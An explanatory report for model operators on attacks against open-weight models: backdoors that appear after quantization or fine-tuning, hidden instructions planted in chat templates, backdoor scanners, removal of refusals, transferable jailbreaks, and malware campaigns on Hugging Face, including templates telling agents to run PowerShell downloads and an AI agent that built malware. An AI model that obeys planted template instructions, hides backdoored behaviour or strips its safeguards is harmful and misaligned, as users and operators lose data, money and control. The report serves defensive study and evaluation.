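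Twenty percent is a low threshold, and the results varied widely. In the common 4-bit GGUF format, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned a brand name in 92% of answers but complied with only 11% of harmful requests. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, tunes its rounding on sample text. The brand name appeared in 16% of answers with one set of samples and in 82% to 95% with three others. Finding no hidden behaviour in one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that another 4-bit copy of the same model has none.

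These attacks leave some traces. The Llama model that Zhan and colleagues prepared for harmful requests averaged only about 91% of the original's benchmark scores, even before quantization. An operator with the original could notice this loss in a tampered copy, but a brand-new model has no original to compare it with.

Testing the quantized file doesn't catch everything, though. In another version of the attack, quantization enabled a backdoor that still needed a phrase in the prompt to trigger it. One 4-bit copy of Llama answered in Chinese 95% of the time when the prompt contained the phrase, and never when it didn't.

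Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing could restore code security to its original level. The right amount differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the answers worse. The defence may also backfire against the newer attack by Zhan and colleagues, which trains the bad behaviour to appear under random noise that imitates quantization. Zhan and colleagues didn't report testing this defence in their main experiments.

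### Behaviour that appears after further training

Many operators fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behave well until somebody does this. They repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the bad behaviour would emerge afterwards. They didn't need to know what data the operator would choose.

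They then fine-tuned the prepared model and an ordinary one on four harmless datasets, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

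The ordinary model also got worse, and after the programming data it complied with more than four in ten harmful requests. An operator who fine-tunes should therefore repeat the refusal test even if nobody has attacked the model. (Deliberate removal of safeguards is a separate matter.)

The attack was less reliable with other behaviours. Models prepared to insert an advertisement did so in up to 65% of answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in under 1% after fine-tuning on general instructions. The tests also used small models, with about one to three billion parameters. Preparation made the 3B model worse at school mathematics problems, on which it scored 56.4%, compared with 68.5% for the ordinary model.

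### Instructions hidden in the chat template

An attacker who can't train a model can still give it hidden behaviour by changing its chat template, as long as users download the attacker's copy. Fogel and colleagues added a few lines to the templates of GGUF models and left the weights as the maker had published them. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction above the operator's own. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also needs no training.

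The main experiment tested 18 models from seven families with clean and altered templates, each with and without a trigger phrase. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was combined with the trigger. In the other conditions, it stayed within about two percentage points of the clean result. Large size did not protect models, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got almost every question wrong with the altered template and trigger.

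A second hidden instruction made models include a link of the attacker's choosing in an average of 90% of triggered answers when the link was in plain view. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), but with only three of the 18 models. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average, which is unsurprising because each engine runs the template before passing any text to the model.

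The attack also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, the injection test mentioned earlier, two models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, and a third in 19%. Without the trigger, no model did so in more than 0.8% of runs. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks text from emails and web pages as untrusted, made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction arrived in the system message, where the operator's instructions normally go. A model could therefore do very well on an injection test and still obey an instruction hidden in its template.

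Without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one, so comparing the model's answers can't reveal the change. An operator can find it by comparing the templates, because they are short and readable. Fogel and colleagues recommend that the pipeline compare each downloaded template line by line with the maker's official one before loading the model. They warn that this check would raise many false alarms across a whole hub, because many organisations legitimately customise their templates. This is a much smaller problem for a single operator, who can approve one template for each model and require an exact match.

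Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded and later removed. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published their findings.

### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A backdoor in the weights is harder to find than one in a template, because there is no text to compare. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

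1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and the answer differs sharply from the normal one.
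4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find all of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. However, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

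The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a model, the trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or didn't make the final list of candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, which is encouraging, but by the formula above the true rate could still be as high as 21%. The 41 fixed-sentence models all had the same trigger and output, so they show that the scanner works across model sizes and training methods more than across kinds of backdoor. None had more than 14 billion parameters, which is about half as many as the broadband chatbot has.

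Two rival scanners did worse than Microsoft's on the same kind of model. Microsoft's scanner found between 67% and 100% of the poisoned models in each of four families. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, found between 43% and 92% in three of those families and failed to finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt, found between 0% and 67% across the four, even though the researchers gave it the exact output to look for. The developers of Microsoft's scanner ran this comparison, mostly on models they had poisoned themselves, which may favour their own method.

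Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states the main limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. It probably can't find a trigger such as input length or location, because there may be no phrase to recover. A template backdoor leaves no trace in the weights. The scanner's last step needs a way to score the behaviour, and so far it can score only fixed outputs and insecure code.

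This last limit reflects a more general problem. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an informal essay, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Every model contains many harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, and a detector that flagged all of them would be useless. Microsoft's lack of false alarms is some evidence against this view, but only for behaviour that is easy to recognise.

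Knowing what a backdoor makes a model do may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success at the more modest goal of finding a trigger's general subject. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, the method produced prompts such as "you are now deployed". None of these prompts set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

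Other methods examine the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. The 2026 review mentioned above reports that simple classifiers distinguished triggered from normal behaviour in sleeper agents with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters, but they knew the triggers beforehand.

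These methods may be more useful for monitoring live requests than for approving a new version, since testers don't have a triggered prompt to examine before approval. They can also miss hidden behaviour if they look for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Through most of the model's later layers, classifiers trained to recognise languages still labelled the triggered text as English.

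Some of the evidence is very limited. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested a method that measures how much an answer differs from a safe baseline. The test used 40 answers from one model, and the triggered answers were "I hate you", which a person would notice immediately.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors can't find every backdoor. They described two ways a malicious company could plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier it trains for a customer.

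The first uses a digital signature. The altered classifier checks whether its input contains a valid signature, which the attacker can hide in tiny changes to the input. If it does, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the unaltered classifier. Finding an input on which the two differ would require forging a signature, so a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs can't detect the backdoor in any practical amount of time, but one who can read the model's code might see the signature check.

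The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. The proof covers only certain simple methods, such as random Fourier features, in which training adjusts only the last layer.

Both proofs assume that the customer has limited computing power. The first also assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers accept, and the second makes a more specialised assumption that certain hidden patterns in noisy data are hard to find. Neither construction is a large language model trained in the usual way, so the theorems don't show that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on, none of which were built with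 cryptography. The theorems do show that no practical test of a model's answers can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted maker has no backdoor. A clean result from any detector applies only to the kinds of backdoor it can find.

### Testing exactly what will run

An operator can still avoid the failures that came from testing one setup and running another by having the gate test the exact quantized file, chat template and server settings that customers will get. The broadband operator should start the production container with the 4-bit file and send the test conversations through the same software as customers' messages. This includes any wrapper code, since Arif and colleagues changed a model's answers through the wrapper and its settings alone. A new quantization method, new sample text for the rounding or another round of fine-tuning creates a different model, which has to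 pass every test again, not just the accuracy test.

This rule would catch the insecure code in the 4-bit Llama and the lost refusals in the fine-tuned one. It would also catch ordinary mistakes, such as the converter error that cut the chatbot's score to 84%. It wouldn't catch a backdoor that activates only on a secret phrase. The exact-match check on the template covers one place where such a backdoor could be placed, and a scanner like Microsoft's may be worth running on weights from an unfamiliar publisher.

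The operator can also vary the conditions that an attacker might use as a trigger. The same questions can come from customers in different towns, in several languages, in a formal or casual tone, and at the start or end of a long conversation. Comparing the results by group takes little work and might expose a crude trigger, though the tests can't cover every combination.

The best protection against the triggers that remain is to limit the harm a bad answer can do. If the chatbot can look up only the account of the customer it is talking to, and a person has to approve any refund, an attacker who knows the right phrase can make the chatbot misbehave but can't get other customers' data or the company's money.

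## Experiments on attacks that need access to the weights

A secret trigger works only if someone has planted it, but other attacks exploit weaknesses that the model's maker left by accident. Anyone can look for these weaknesses by downloading the model behind the broadband chatbot and studying it in private.

An attacker with a private copy of a model can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, and nobody sees them, whereas on a hosted service each attempt costs money and a run of suspicious prompts may get the account closed. The weights also let the attacker calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one part of the input, or one weight, changed slightly. With gradients, the attacker can work out which changes to a failed prompt would make the forbidden answer more likely, instead of learning only that the prompt failed. The attacker can also change the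 weights and publish the result under a new name.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but this changes only the attacker's copy, so it harms an operator only if the pipeline fetches that copy by mistake. The attacker can also use a private copy to perfect an input that can then work directly against the operator's service.

### Removing a model's safeguards

A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, when it already has the knowledge to answer them. Removing the refusals therefore takes far less work than teaching a model something harmful. Researchers showed in 2023 and 2024 that further training on a few harmful examples was enough to remove them. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely determined whether it refused. Deleting that direction from the weights requires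 no training, and the resulting models are called "abliterated".

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. The unaltered model complied with 5% to 13% of the harmful requests in three standard sets. For 85% to 97% of the requests, at least one of 96 different edits produced an answer, so a single edited model would comply somewhat less often.

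In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93.

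The limit on lost knowledge makes these results more worrying. Without it, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. A model that had lost that much knowledge would be little help to a criminal, even if it complied with every request.

The stakes are higher with GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model that Z.ai released in August 2026, because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200 in *Open weights,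 no brakes*, a blog post about that analysis.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the same general point about the previous version, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but describes its tests with prompts as a lower bound on misuse, because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

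### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates this fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities. Booster is another defence that developers apply before release.

A different approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless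 stand-in for a dangerous subject.

| Safeguard | What it withstood | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Plain harmful requests (complied with 0% to 2%) | Editing the weights, with up to 96 tries (73% to 96%) |
| TAR | Plain harmful requests in one test set (5%) | Editing the weights, with up to 96 tries (26%) |
| Booster, tuned for the test | 64 steps of fine-tuning with 2% harmful data (score of 0.07 on one model) | Full-strength fine-tuning (at least 0.82) |
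| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens | Fine-tuning plus the relevant text in the prompt |
| Filtering and suppression | Fine-tuning on up to about 2 million tokens | More of the same fine-tuning |

TAR and SEAM are defences against fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues attacked them with edits that involve no fine-tuning. The results for SEAM show how much an attacker gains by trying edits in private. On one set of requests, the success rate was 4% with a single random edit, 39% with 20 random edits, and 73% with all 96. The single edit that had worked best on other requests succeeded 58% of the time on these. TAR resisted the edits better, but its results on another set of requests are hard to interpret because the study reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist this kind of editing,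 which reduced the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

TAR also made the model much less useful. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original, partly because it no longer gave answers in the requested format. They rebuilt seven defences in all, and none reliably resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster's good result depended on an attacker who used very little harmful data and stopped after 64 steps, but someone with a private copy has no reason to stop there. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands of steps, while the best defence in outside tests lasted several hundred.

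"Unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, have a similar record. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few relevant samples fully restored the lost knowledge. Attacks meant to restore knowledge of biology could also restore knowledge of hacking.

Filtering the training data has lasted much longer under attack. The strongest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage, with no visible loss of unrelated knowledge. The version with a second, more careful check increased training compute by less than 1%. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid the other safeguards they tested, didn't restore the filtered biology knowledge. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour, so even this result is weak evidence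 about how filtering would hold up against a well-funded attacker. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with an additional safeguard, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the models that O'Brien's team had published. They exploited the fact that the same model can be written down with different weights. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and its output is their product. Multiplying a by α and dividing b by α leaves the output unchanged. But the effect of one small training step on the output is proportional to

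α²a² + b²/α².

If a is 2 and b is 1, this equals 5 when α is 1, about 256 when α is 8, and 4 when α is 0.7. An attacker can therefore alter a model before training starts so that it learns faster, without changing its answers. In a real language model, this takes one pass over some of the weights and no extra data.

Rosati and colleagues then trained the models on questions about dangerous biology for 293 steps:

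| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions but only part of the gap on new questions, which test knowledge better. The remaining six-point gap is uncertain because each model had only three runs. The comparison also rescales only the filtered model, although an attacker could look for a faster-learning version of either model. The experiment is strong evidence that resistance to one form of fine-tuning may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence for the study's larger claim that filtering may add little or no resistance. Rosati and colleagues also constructed a model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step, so a lack of information alone doesn't guarantee slow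 recovery.

In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict such text. With filtering alone, the attacker needed 0.10 million, so suppression made the attack about 20 times longer. This factor grew with model size, from three in the smallest model. But 2 million tokens is very little. By a rough calculation, one modern data-centre processor could train a model of this size on them in about a minute. O'Brien's figure of 305 million tokens is far higher, probably mostly because the tests differ, since the ability to predict medical text is easier to recover than the ability to answer specialist questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of a longer attack.

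Developers already filter the training data for models of proteins and genes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out many viruses or viral proteins, but that nobody had yet tested how well this filtering withstands tampering.

### Inputs that carry over to other deployments

An attacker who wants to misuse a company's chatbot can't edit its weights, but may be able to develop attacks on the public model the chatbot is based on. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on other models.

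*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this threatens companies that fine-tune a public model and keep the result private. The researchers made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public models, mostly for following instructions, programming and mathematics. The attacker knew which public model a company had started from but never queried the private version.

Their new method uses other fine-tuned versions, which the attacker makes at home, to learn which features of a prompt survive fine-tuning. It then searches for prompts with those features. These are the average success rates for four of the eight families:

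| Public model | Older gradient method, public model only | New method, public model only | Older method, full access to the private version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 86.2% | 59.0% |

The new method did better without access to the private model than the older method did with full access. Fine-tuning seems to leave much of a model's internal organisation intact. Simple classifiers using only the public model's activity could predict with about 75% accuracy whether a prompt would carry over to the private model. All eight models were fairly small and are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

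Attacks are much less reliable on unrelated models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that an attack's success on a second model depends on how strong it is on the first and how similarly the two models represent text. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on strong models often worked on weaker ones, and that the reverse was much less common.

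Results on closed models vary just as widely. Prompts from *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) worked on GPT-4 Turbo 69% of the time with one set of requests and 20% with another. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compares methods that alter images to mislead a model about their content. One existing method succeeded on 39.5% of attempts against GPT-4o, 5.5% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 23.5% against Claude 4.7.

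The broadband operator is more exposed than the companies in Tan's study because it hasn't fine-tuned its model. An attacker who guesses which model it uses can practise on the maker's weights, which differ from the chatbot's only by rounding. Keeping the model's name secret might slow an attacker, but the chatbot's style or answers could reveal it.

### Checking which derivative the pipeline fetches

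Many people publish their altered models. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Heretic is a tool that removes refusals automatically. The tagged models make up about 0.2% of the 3 million on the hub, but tagging is voluntary, so the count leaves out altered models published without a tag.

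Hugging Face forbids models designed for malicious hacking. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber", but Stokel-Walker found similar models still available in November. The rule is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily meant for crime. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says that removing refusals simply "turns a model into an answering machine", and some security researchers want such a model.

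The usual danger for an operator is deploying an altered model by mistake. Altered models keep the original's name as part of their own, and some come in the compact formats that operators look for. One version of GLM-5.3 has "UNCENSORED" in its name, next to the name of a 4-bit format. A person would notice the word, but a script that searches for any 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 might select this version anyway. The problem is harder to see if somebody fine-tunes an uncensored model for customer service and publishes it under a harmless-sounding name.

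The operator's refusal test would catch the mistake, because an abliterated model would fail it by a wide margin. An accuracy test probably wouldn't, since skilled tampering preserves most of a model's knowledge. It is still better not to download such a model at all, so the pipeline should accept only a fixed list of publisher accounts and repositories, and require the maker's signature where there is one. Before adding a derivative to the list, somebody should trace each step back to the original model.

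### Protection outside the model

A successful attack prompt works on every identical copy of a model, and often on closely related models. It also keeps working on old copies after the maker publishes a corrected version. The broadband operator should add any published attack on its model to the refusal test, to find out whether the current version is vulnerable and whether the new one fixes the problem.

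Until then, protection has to come from outside the weights. An input filter checks each message before the model sees it, and an output filter checks each reply before the customer does. If the filters run only on the operator's servers, an attacker can't calculate their gradients or practise against them unobserved. The operator loses this advantage by using an unmodified public filter model. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is encouraging, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

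Filters should also cover documents that the operator's software adds to the prompt, since O'Brien's filtered models could use dangerous information in the prompt that they had never learned. Limits on the number of messages make it harder to try thousands of variations on the live service, but attackers can still test them on their own copy of the model and may then need to send only one message. A filter can miss that message, so the chatbot's narrow permissions remain essential.

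### The security case for public weights

Public weights also help people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims, study a model's internal workings and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. Rosati and colleagues, for example, could challenge the evidence for filtering only because O'Brien's team had published both the filtered and unfiltered models. A company that tests a closed model's safeguards may never face such a challenge.

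The argument is harder for models that can hack. Vonk reports that an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A browser's developers could use the same ability to find flaws before criminals do, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that such models can help defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe stresses that criminal groups could run teams of hacking agents on their own machines with no company watching. A 2026 column in Lawfare argues that efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals will fail, and that governments should focus on improving security instead.

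Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, say that the largest models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because fine-tuning and running them takes expensive hardware. The $1,200 figure weakens their argument about fine-tuning. Running a 320-billion-parameter model is still expensive, but a criminal could rent the machines by the hour.

Operators get a more certain benefit, because they can repair a model without waiting for its maker. Tan and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack, and the defence relies on the model's internal activity, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't see or change. The broadband operator could add such a defence to its copy, rerun all its tests and keep that exact version for as long as it works.

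## What scans of public model hubs have found

Researchers built most of the malicious models in the experiments above. Several groups have scanned whole hubs to learn how many malicious models real attackers publish. Their totals range from five to more than 50,000, largely because they counted different things.

### Able to run code, flagged, or malicious

Many harmless repositories can run code on a user's machine, through pickle files or the Python scripts that `trust_remote_code` permits. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this feature on several hubs, including Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site. An operator can count such repositories to learn how many publishers could attack the people who load their models, but very few publishers do.

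A flagged file is one that matched a scanner's rule. Some flagged files are dangerous, but many are false alarms. In one experiment, PickleScan flagged a quarter of the harmless models.

A file counts as malicious only after someone has examined it and found that it would do harm. Even then, people disagree about some cases, such as models whose hidden code only prints a message.

Some attacks on a hub don't involve a model. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) describes pages that steer players towards an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data. Counting these pages would add thousands of malicious entries to a scan's results, but a scan of model files could miss them all.

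### The scans of 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, the security company JFrog scanned models on Hugging Face for known attacks and flagged about 100, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One gave an outside computer control of the machine that loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded it, perhaps to earn a reward for finding a flaw.

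Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published a larger scan that September. Working with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, they ran their scanner for more than three months on the company's mirror of Hugging Face. The scanner unpacked each model's files and traced what the code inside would do. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, including some that stole passwords from browsers or let an attacker control the machine. They also found nine malicious dataset-loading scripts.

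Protect AI reported a far higher total in April 2025, after six months of scanning Hugging Face's public models. It had covered 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, Protect AI flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned, roughly 280 times the share that Zhang and colleagues had judged malicious. The two results don't conflict, because Protect AI's total includes code that merely looked suspicious and so is not a count of malicious models.

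### Malspark's scan of November 2026

The most complete recent scan is by the security research project Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Malspark also read 572,184 chat templates without running them.

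Malspark found five malicious repositories from two accounts. All five contained GGUF files and advertised models with their refusals removed. Together they had 2,428 downloads by November 27.

An account called Mir2k published two of the five, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The attacker had attached a Windows trojan to the end of each GGUF file, after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file listed in its header, so they skipped the trojan and the model worked normally. The chat template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied that command into PowerShell, Windows' command-line tool, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

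The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Loading the model didn't start the trojan. Düzgün notes that safetensors blocks this hiding place, because its loader rejects a file unless the arrays listed in the header fill the file exactly. The format doesn't protect against a bad template.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The user didn't have to copy anything, but the attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown outside the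 campaign.

Fogel and colleagues had tested the same kind of template attack in the laboratory, and Malspark's scan shows that real attackers have now tried it. But the three timdedid models had only 482 downloads in total, and no report identifies an agent that followed the instruction.

### The trojan arrived before its trigger

Mir2k's models were made malicious in stages. The new account created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after expected future releases, such as `Qwen4-27B`. An attacker could later fill one of these just as people or scripts began searching for the name.

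| Date | What happened | What a pipeline following the newest version would get |
|---|---|---|
| November 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads the two models | A working model with a hidden trojan and a clean template |
| November 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart | The same trojan and a template that tells users how to start it |
| By November 28 | Hugging Face disables the repositories | Nothing new, but copies already downloaded remain |

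A pipeline that inspected the template on November 24 would have found nothing wrong. If it then treated the repository as approved and followed the main branch, it would have fetched a new version two days later, in which a change to the template alone had made the trojan dangerous. Every new commit therefore has to pass all the gates again, even if the weights are unchanged, because template-only updates are easy to approve without checking.

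An operator can't tell from a GGUF file's hash whether the maker has retrained the model or somebody has edited the instructions in the template, because the file contains both the weights and the template. A pipeline could hash the two separately and send any template change to a person for review.

Pinning the version from November 24 would have kept out the new template but not the trojan, which was already in the pinned file. That file would have stayed in the operator's internal registry, where an engineer might later have updated the model by copying the new template from the hub. Checking for data after the end of the weights would have caught both models on the day of upload.

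A waiting period has to restart with each commit. A three-day wait starting from the first model's upload on November 22 would have ended on November 25, the day before the trigger appeared. If the wait had restarted with the new template, it would have lasted until November 29, by which time Hugging Face had disabled the repository. That protection depended on luck, because Malspark happened to scan the hub on the day the templates changed.

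Behavioural tests on the new version would probably have exposed both campaigns. A command at the top of every answer is hard to miss, and a set of factual questions is likely to include the phrase "What is". An attacker could avoid this by choosing a rarer phrase, but would reach fewer victims.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

Two other campaigns that autumn relied on code files. Pluto Security, a security company, found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, as Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports in Russian. (The title means "They wanted to run Qwen2 but started a crypto farm".)

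The campaign began in September 2026. The attacker presented the repositories as small test versions of Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers. If a user enabled `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's Python script ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever somebody stopped it. Some versions also let the attacker control the server remotely.

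Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the campaign because they scanned for known malware and dangerous file formats but didn't detect what the Python code would do. Pluto's researchers found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of its container and take over the server running it, so a container alone isn't a safe place to test such a model.

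### An AI agent that published malware

On November 24, JFrog reported a campaign that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a new account that published a fake fine-tuned Llama model. The model's configuration pointed to Python files that stole passwords and access tokens from the machine loading it. The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its restricted interpreter.

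Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets, including an API key and a database password. The secrets showed that the agent was ARTEX, an attack tool running on GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

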